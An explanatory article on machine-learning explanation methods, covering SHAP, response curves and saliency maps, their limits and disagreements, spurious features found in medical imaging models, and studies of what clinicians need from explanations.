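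| Order | High utilisation (U) | Late payments (L) | Short history (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, L, H | −60 | −90 | −20 |
| U, H, L | −60 | −90 | −20 |
| L, U, H | −100 | −50 | −20 |
| L, H, U | −100 | −50 | −20 |
| H, U, L | −60 | −90 | −20 |
| H, L, U | −100 | −50 | −20 |
| Average | −80 | −70 | −20 |

The extra 40-point deduction goes to whichever of utilisation and late payments comes later. Each comes later in three of the six orders, so its average includes half of the deduction. The three averages sum to −170, the difference between 700 and 530.

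The attribution of −80 is utilisation's share of the gap, and not the 100 points that low utilisation would add.

Most analysts calculate Shapley values with SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. SHAP usually averages over a group of reference cases, often a sample of the training data, and the values depend on which cases are chosen. The number of possible sets of features doubles with each additional feature, from eight sets for three features to more than a million for 20, so the software generally estimates the values from a sample of these sets.

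Borgonovo and colleagues note that SHAP, like shuffling, can produce impossible cases because it combines one person's values with another's. In the earlier example of the model x1 − x2, with a reference of 0 for both features, a case in which both equal 2 receives attributions of +2 and −2. This looks as though two strong effects had cancelled out, although the model gives 0 for every case that can occur.

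### Response curves

A response curve shows how the output changes as one feature varies. For a single case, the analyst keeps the other features fixed, tries a range of values for the chosen feature and plots the outputs. This is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Averaging the curves for all cases gives a partial dependence plot:

PD(z) = average over all cases of f(x with feature j set to z)

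In the loan model, high utilisation subtracts 100 points for people with late payments and 60 for everyone else. If the eight profiles are equally common, the partial dependence plot falls from 665 to 585, a drop of 80 points that applies to none of them. The individual curves show that the effect of utilisation depends on whether a person has late payments, a difference hidden by the average.

Both kinds of curve can pass through impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch suggest marking the part of each individual curve where similar cases exist. An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot avoids most of the problem by making only small changes to real cases. The analyst divides the feature's range into narrow intervals and takes the cases that fall inside each one. For these cases, the analyst calculates how much the output changes between the interval's lower and upper ends and averages the results.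 Adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve. For a smooth model, this approximates

ALE(z) = integral from the lowest value to z of E[ ∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = t ] dt

where ∂f/∂xⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to feature j and E is the average over cases in which that feature equals t. Like partial dependence, it is still an average, so it can also hide differences between people.

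### Heat maps and image edits

An image may have hundreds of thousands of pixels, so attribution methods for images usually display their numbers as a heat map, also known as a saliency map. The simplest method takes an image and a trained network and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the output would change with a tiny change in each pixel. A gradient can be close to zero even when a larger change would matter a great deal. Integrated Gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference image r, often completely black, to the real image x:

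IG(j) = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × integral from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂xⱼ evaluated at r + a(x − r), da

Other methods edit the image and record how the output changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists several, including one that learns which areas to blur and one that covers random parts of the image. These methods directly measure the effect of removing part of an image. But an image with a black square in it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the change in output may be partly due to the square itself.

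A heat map can look convincing and have little to do with the model. For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. A random network has learned nothing, so a method that still gives much the same map cannot help debug the trained one. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that proved insensitive included Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

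These failures depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to recognise one or the other. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Passing is still fairly weak evidence that a method works, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong area.

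### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several attribution methods on the same output and hope that the results agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most worried when methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed.

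The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets: a version of SHAP, four gradient methods, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near a case. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Agreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they worked with large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they worked with single pixels.

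Two methods can rank features differently and both be correct. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, whereas Shapley values divide a prediction's difference from a reference case among the features. It is more worrying that, in 86 per cent of responses to a separate online study, people chose between methods by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite, or admitted they did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. This removes the need to choose between methods, but they can agree and still all be misleading.

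### What an attribution cannot establish

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a common use of attributions, predicting how a model would behave if a feature changed, can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, every feature receives the attribution its function would receive alone.

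A model with one feature shows why these properties do not help. Suppose a score depends only on income, an applicant scores 600, and the reference group averages 580. Completeness forces the attribution to be +20. But with these same numbers, the score could either rise or fall as income increases from the applicant's level, so nobody could tell from +20 whether earning slightly more would help.

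The theorem extends this to many features. For any two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near a given case, there are models that respond in those ways but have the same attribution for the feature. In the worst case, a test that uses only the attribution therefore does no better than a coin toss. The theorem requires the feature to take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few, and the reference to include values outside the neighbourhood of interest. The type of model must also allow the response curve to bend freely, as ordinary neural networks do. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods recover correctly, or to the loan model with its three yes-or-no features.

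To check whether the result mattered for typical models as well as the hardest ones, the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests looked at single pixels, while people reading a heat map normally look at whole regions.

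*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features can fail even for simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can avoid this problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. For the loan applicant, this means entering low utilisation and reading the model's output, which is 630. The method needs many runs when many features can change together. With 10 features and a limit on how fast the output can change, it needs about 20,000 runs to have a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a small effect.

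Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a broader conclusion that also covers gradients, rules and counterfactual explanations. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs for other cases that was still possible given the output being explained. This is a very weak requirement, but SHAP does not meet it for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can separate every case from all the others. So for any finite set of other cases, and any choice of outputs for them, some tree gives those outputs and still produces the same SHAP values for the case being explained. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help. SHAP becomes informative once the reader knows that the tree has a limited depth.

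Counterfactual explanations are informative even for complex models if they give the nearest case with a different decision, because every closer case must then have the original decision. In practice, software usually finds a nearby case without proving that it is the nearest, so some closer cases may also have a different decision.

These results concern tabular data and what a reader can conclude with certainty. A developer looking for bugs can still get useful hints from SHAP and then test them, but a person who has only the explanation must rely on it without being able to test it.

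### Explanations with added information

If attributions fail because the reader knows too little about the model, the provider could supply the missing information. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes accompanying an explanation with a card that states how far the explanation holds and explains in plain language what the reader can conclude from it.

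One example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The bank refuses an applicant and advises them to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, the advice still holds if they save more, but not if they open a current account. Changes to their housing or other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. A card for the applicant in the loan model could be more reassuring. Every profile with low utilisation leads to approval, so the advice to lower utilisation would hold whatever happened to the other two features.

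In their other example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease in a 43-year-old patient, and SHAP gives age an attribution of −0.22. In a plot of similar patients, the SHAP value of age rises with age, so the doctor might assume the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. The researchers show a case in which such a plot rises but the patient's predicted risk falls, because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features.

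To make the card, the provider takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age in the model and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the SHAP plot. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to how the prediction changes with age among similar patients. If they are far apart, the card doesn't make the plot usable, and the doctor would have to enter a different age for this patient and see what the model predicts. The researchers also prove that SHAP values become informative when the provider guarantees that they vary little enough within a region that contains real cases.

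## What feature reliance reveals about why models succeed or fail

Measuring feature reliance shows how much a model depends on a feature, but not whether it should. A model may depend on a spurious feature, one that predicts the outcome in the training data but not reliably where the model is used. Such a model can still test well, because test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases.

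Medicine has several well-documented examples. Most of the studies measure accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate model, which learned readable rules, included the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

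*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explained why the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home, without the care that had kept their risk low.

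The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing the asthma feature, but they did not know what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, the networks might have scored them as low risk too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It also treated asthma as protective, but they could see the weight and change it.

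For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, of 14,199 patients, using an interpretable model that adds up a curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. Nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based model had no rule about it, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

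Testing the model on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because those with asthma had also received intensive care and the model was right to predict that few of them would die. An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the feature and retraining might work less well, because the new model could recover part of the pattern from correlated features such as wheezing. The paper does not test an edited model on patients. A proper test would be hard to arrange because it would need patients with asthma who had not received the extra care.

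### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

A neural network that reads X-rays has no asthma term to inspect, and its spurious features can be details no doctor would think to record. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the other two sources.

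A network trained on chest images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC also fell when the researchers tested it on each original source separately, to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs looked like, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. This suggests that the network gained much of its apparent accuracy by recognising where each image came from.

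The researchers trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have removed the hospital's signature, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95 per cent certainty.

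The researchers then varied the link between hospital and disease. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5 per cent of each group had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
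| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network was about equally accurate in both tests when the hospital did not predict the disease. When the hospital strongly predicted it, the network scored higher at the original hospitals and lower in Indiana. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is good evidence that differences in disease rates between hospitals can produce a spurious feature.

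Training and using a model at a single hospital may not avoid this. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 per cent accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

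### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The groups had often taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources could serve as a clue. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, with positive images from a public collection gathered largely from figures in scientific papers and negative images from NIH.

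The AUC was 0.992 on new images from these sources and 0.76 on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers had hoped that training on the Spanish images would work better, because the positive and negative cases came from the same region, but the AUC still fell from 0.995 on new Spanish images to 0.70 on the original collection. Simpler networks and networks trained with a stricter definition of a positive image showed similar drops.

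Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. The researchers tested these clues by editing the images. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the network's estimate for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size generally had much less effect, so editing alone did not explain the rise. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the estimate.

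The detectors probably also used some real signs of disease. When the researchers trained another kind of network to make negative images look positive, it made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does, but also altered the markers and borders. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease.

### The diagnostic procedure

Together, these studies suggest a general procedure for finding out why a model succeeds or fails.

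1. Inspect what the model relies on, using its own structure if it is interpretable and a post-hoc explanation if it is not.
2. Form a hypothesis about why the feature predicts the outcome in the training data. This usually requires knowledge of how people collected the data, such as which patients went to intensive care or which scanner each department used.
3. Change the feature, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. A control edit, such as swapping random patches, helps to rule out the possibility that any edit would have had the same effect.
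4. Test the model on data in which the feature and the outcome no longer go together. These can come from another hospital, or from a sample with equal disease rates at each hospital.
5. Repair the model and repeat the tests, including tests for faults that the repair may have introduced.

The training set may already contain suitable data for the fourth step. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for checking text classifiers, looks for texts that contain a suspected cue but lack the label it suggests. If the word "refund" usually appears in complaints, for example, the useful messages are those that mention a refund but are not complaints. The method compares how often the model mislabels these messages as complaints with how often it makes the same mistake when the cue is absent. It then generates edited texts, a more resource-intensive stage, only for cues that pass this check.

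A suspicious correlation in the data does not show that a model uses it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings in which a target sound came with an irrelevant one, such as birdsong with wind. Removing the irrelevant sound significantly reduced performance for four of the five pairs. For the fifth, a dog with a ticking clock, the researchers found no evidence that the model learned to use the clock.

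### Repairing a chest X-ray model

Spurious features have remained a problem as medical models have grown. Many developers now build on foundation models, which are large models that others have trained on broad collections of data. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that if such a model learns a spurious feature, many systems built on it can inherit that feature.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the whole procedure to recent chest X-ray models, including two foundation models. They suspected that models trained to detect many diseases at once would treat one disease as evidence of another, because sick patients often have several. To test this, they built an image editor that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists judged 93 per cent of 800 edited images realistic.

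Adding one disease to an image changed the models' predictions for the others. Even in Ark+, the foundation model least affected, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these increases may have been correct, because the editor sometimes added more than the researchers requested. When they asked for fluid in the lungs, for example, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92 per cent of images. But such additions can't easily explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia.

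The researchers then trained a new model on real NIH images and edited versions of them, and compared it with an existing model trained only on real NIH images. On new NIH images, the new model had an AUC of 0.901 for fluid in the lungs, compared with 0.766 for the existing model. On images from a Spanish hospital, the improvement was smaller, from 0.762 to 0.796, and the AUC for lung masses fell slightly, from 0.841 to 0.833. Ark+, which was trained on many more sources, was still more accurate on the Spanish images for most diseases.

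The repair also introduced a new fault. Each edited image had only one added disease, and the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden this, but repeating the original editing test revealed it.

### Knee pain that standard grading missed

A model can also succeed because it relies on something that experts have overlooked. In the United States, Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the standard grade, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, may miss damage inside the knee.

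In 2021, researchers tested these explanations with X-rays of 4,172 people with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade a radiologist would give. This choice was essential because a network trained to predict the grades would probably have reproduced their omissions.

The network's predictions for patients it had not seen accounted for 43 per cent of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the standard grade accounted for 9 per cent. Neither predicted an individual's pain well. The network explained 16 per cent of the variation between patients, and the grade 10 per cent.

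The network's score still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for race, income and education, and it predicted pain better than the standard grade within each group. This is evidence against the possibility that the network relied on a spurious feature, for example by inferring race or income from the X-ray and predicting more pain for groups that report more. The score also outperformed the grade when the researchers trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth. Covering parts of the image showed that the prediction depended mainly on medically relevant regions of the correct knee.

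The heat map would have been weak evidence without the other tests. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes a network that Hill and colleagues trained to predict, from knee X-rays alone, whether patients avoided eating refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, and it had heat maps too.

The diversity of the training data helps to explain the pain model's success. A network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the standard grade did. Networks trained on diverse samples of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

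The features that radiologists already record only partly explained the network's score, so the score seems to contain something new, but the researchers could not identify exactly what. They estimated that using the score could raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11 to 22 per cent, but this was speculative because they did not observe how surgeons make decisions.

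### Implausible features and plausible ones

Checking whether a feature makes medical or financial sense, as people usually do, helps identify features to question but is a poor way to decide whether they are legitimate. Asthma's apparent protective effect in the pneumonia model seems absurd, yet *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) called the model a good one for health insurers. An insurer predicting deaths under existing care should include the effect of that care, but a hospital deciding whether to provide the care should not count on its effect in advance.

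Conversely, a feature can look medically sensible and still be harmful. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network that detects tubes will appear to detect collapsed lungs. Hospitals elsewhere use the same treatment, so the network may do well there too. A diagnosis is most useful before treatment, but as Zech and colleagues point out, the network could miss a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department and doesn't yet have a tube.

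A model can use the wrong feature even when it relies on the right part of an image. A heat map that highlights the expected area cannot show what the network detected there. *Mask of Truth*, which covered different parts of medical images and measured the effect on several networks, found this limitation in explanations for eye photographs.

According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Software can find features that might be spurious, but someone who knows the task has to judge them. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) reached a similar conclusion after its method found that patients with COVID-19 in one dataset tended to be closer to the scanner than those without it. The statistics alone could not establish whether this was a sign of disease or only a result of how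 staff took the images.

If a model will guide decisions, it is useful to test whether a feature would still predict the outcome at the time of the decision and after people start acting on the model's output. Asthma and chest tubes fail this test because their link with the outcome depends on treatment the patient may not have received yet.

### Finding a spurious feature that nobody has mentioned

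In many of these cases, the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. DeGrave and colleagues knew that their positive and negative images came from different places. A hospital employee checking a finished model may not have that kind of information.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would help in this situation. They planted a spurious feature, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, in one class of training images. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model relied on the feature, they added it to images the model had put in other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85 per cent of those images moved to the class with the planted feature, and normal if fewer than 10 per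 cent moved for any class or feature.

The heat maps usually highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they were unreliable for the blur. They also often highlighted the tag when the model did not use it. For the dog photographs, the researchers compared gradient heat maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model. A person could not have told which model was faulty from seeing the tag highlighted.

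The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious features. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: a heat map, a measure of how much the output depended on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the output.

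| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw a heat map or named concepts gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal model, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But the spurious model's median rating was still neutral. Only participants who had both a warning and the named concepts clearly rejected it. Named concepts can reveal a spurious feature only if someone has already thought to include it among them.

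Later work has not settled the question. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even when the spurious feature is unknown. However, it scores explanation methods, and a method's explanations can contain information that distinguishes a faulty model from a sound one even if a person cannot see it. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that heat maps helped people familiar with machine learning choose between models. Its sample was too small to detect slight improvements, and its models were faulty because of mislabelled data, not spurious features.

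### Explanations compared with external testing

Testing a model on data from elsewhere can reveal a problem without anyone having to suspect a particular feature. A hospital that saw the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in the pneumonia study would have known something was wrong, even if nobody had thought about metal tokens. On the evidence so far, external testing is a better first check than asking someone to look through heat maps.

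When a model that detects pneumonia is less accurate at a new hospital, the drop alone does not show why. The hospital's patients may have milder disease, or its radiologists may use a different standard for recording pneumonia. Zech and colleagues note that accuracy can even rise on external data if the labels there are cleaner. Finding the cause still requires inspecting the model and changing the suspected feature.

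External testing can also miss a spurious feature that is present in both the training data and the external data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, with an AUC of about 0.95 or more on data from other hospitals. If either was associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector could use it and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should require explanations before using such models. Their study supports the more specific requirement that someone test what the explanations suggest by editing the images.

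The asthma pattern might also have passed an external test, since other hospitals could have sent patients with asthma to intensive care too. Researchers found it because they could read one of the models and knew enough about asthma to doubt what they read.

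## What clinicians, patients and medical regulators need

Suppose software estimates that a patient on a hospital ward has a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts the doctor on duty. The doctor may have only a few minutes to respond, whereas the researchers who found spurious features in X-ray models could spend months editing images and retraining networks. The doctor, the patient, the hospital and the regulator all have decisions to make about the estimate or the software behind it.

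| User | What they must be able to do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician at the bedside | Decide whether to examine, test or treat the patient now | What changed in the patient to raise the risk, how certain the estimate is, and for which patients the model tends to be wrong |
| Patient or relative | Accept or refuse a treatment | What the result means, how certain it is, and whether it changes the options |
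| Hospital choosing a system | Decide whether to use it, and on which wards | How many cases it misses and how many false alarms it gives among patients like the hospital's own |
| Regulator | Decide whether a company may sell it, and on what conditions | What the software is for, how well it works, and how far its users will depend on it |

Only the clinician clearly needs a local explanation of the model's output. The hospital and the regulator mainly need test results. The patient needs an explanation of a medical decision, and the model's estimate is only one part of that.

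### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed 10 clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not thought was at risk. The emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk score for a patient who seemed generally well.

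The clinicians all wanted to know which medically relevant features drove the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They also wanted features they could act on. Age may strongly affect a patient's risk, but mentioning it doesn't help if doctors would treat a patient of any age the same way. In intensive care, they wanted to see what change in the patient's condition had triggered the alarm. Seeing similar past patients seemed useful for a difficult diagnosis but not in an emergency. Counterfactual explanations, which suit a refused borrower well, were also of little use when there was almost no time to act.

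The clinicians could accept errors if they knew why the model made them, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history. They also wanted a measure of certainty with each prediction, and suggested that the software could report only predictions with very high certainty, since staff grow tired of frequent alarms. Published accuracy figures would matter to the clinicians when they first adopted a tool, but they would keep using it only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients. All 10 already knew something about machine learning, and the tools they discussed were imaginary.

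Later interviews suggest that clinicians value explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, and less as they become familiar with a tool. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. Two post-hoc methods each listed three main factors behind an alert. For one patient, the top factor on one list was the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, but the other list omitted it. The clinicians were not very concerned about such disagreements as long as the alert was accurate. However, every alert in the exercise was accurate, and a clinician on a ward cannot know in advance whether an alert is.

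*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews with clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its result if its accuracy was high. One said of busy clinical practice, "I actually want to know less."

Clinicians have more time to consider an explanation when they are choosing a long-term treatment. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 9 of 20 health professionals said they would be more confident in a recommendation if the software explained the rationale, especially if the suggestion was unfamiliar. One clinician, discussing an antidepressant for a patient who was taking aspirin, wanted to see the risk of bleeding with one drug weighed against the risk of weight gain or higher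 blood pressure with another. A list of the features that most influenced the model would not provide this comparison.

Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted error rates, proper clinical testing and information about the training data. A radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". The Toronto clinicians had similarly asked for information about uncertainty and known failures.

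Some clinicians cannot say what explanation they need until they have used a system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian team whose model estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians struggled to answer, even when shown mock-ups. The developers then showed them the model's estimates for real infants, without explanation, and waited for questions.

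The model estimated the first baby's risk at 1 per cent, and the clinicians agreed and had no questions. The second baby's estimate was also 1 per cent, but this time they were slightly worried, and a specialist asked to see what the model had seen. The developers had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video, so they built a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video to let clinicians replay the parts with the highest risk.

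The graph was most useful when the model and the clinicians disagreed. The model put the eighth baby's risk at 76 per cent, although the clinicians had judged it low. The specialist watched the video again and formally assessed the baby's movements, and the baby did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

The study is good evidence that observing clinicians at work can reveal needs that interviews miss. It is weaker evidence that the graph improves diagnosis, because it did not test this and involved only three clinicians and nine infants. The graph, like a heat map, shows where to look but not what the model detected there. In one high-risk stretch, the clinicians noticed a clenched fist, a possible sign of cerebral palsy, but the model may have reacted to something else.

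Clinicians' stated views of AI can also differ from how they use it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. Testing whether explanations help therefore requires measuring clinicians' decisions.

### Experiments on explanations and decisions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

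Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. The improvement of about two points when explanations accompanied the biased model could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

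The explanations did contain signs of the fault. They highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the highlighted information, realise that it was irrelevant and give the prediction less weight. The cases were written, so the clinicians could not examine the patient or ask a colleague, as they might have on a ward.

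An explanation can change how often a clinician follows a model, or it can help the clinician tell when the model is wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but have not necessarily helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

A trial that tests an explanation only with an accurate model may show a benefit, even if the same explanation would do harm with a worse model. Take 100 cases with two possible diagnoses in which a doctor's first opinion differs from the model's output. If the model is right in 70 of them and the doctor follows it half the time, whether or not it is right, the doctor's final diagnosis is correct in 50 cases. If an explanation persuades the doctor to follow the model 60 per cent of the time, again whether or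 not it is right, the number rises to 54. But if the model is right in only 30 of the cases, the same explanation reduces the number from 50 to 46.

This makes some encouraging results harder to interpret. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed possible skin cancers with a model's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and to recognising other lesions, was 79.9 per cent with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. The average improvement was real but small, and it would be useful to know whether it came from cases in which the model was wrong.

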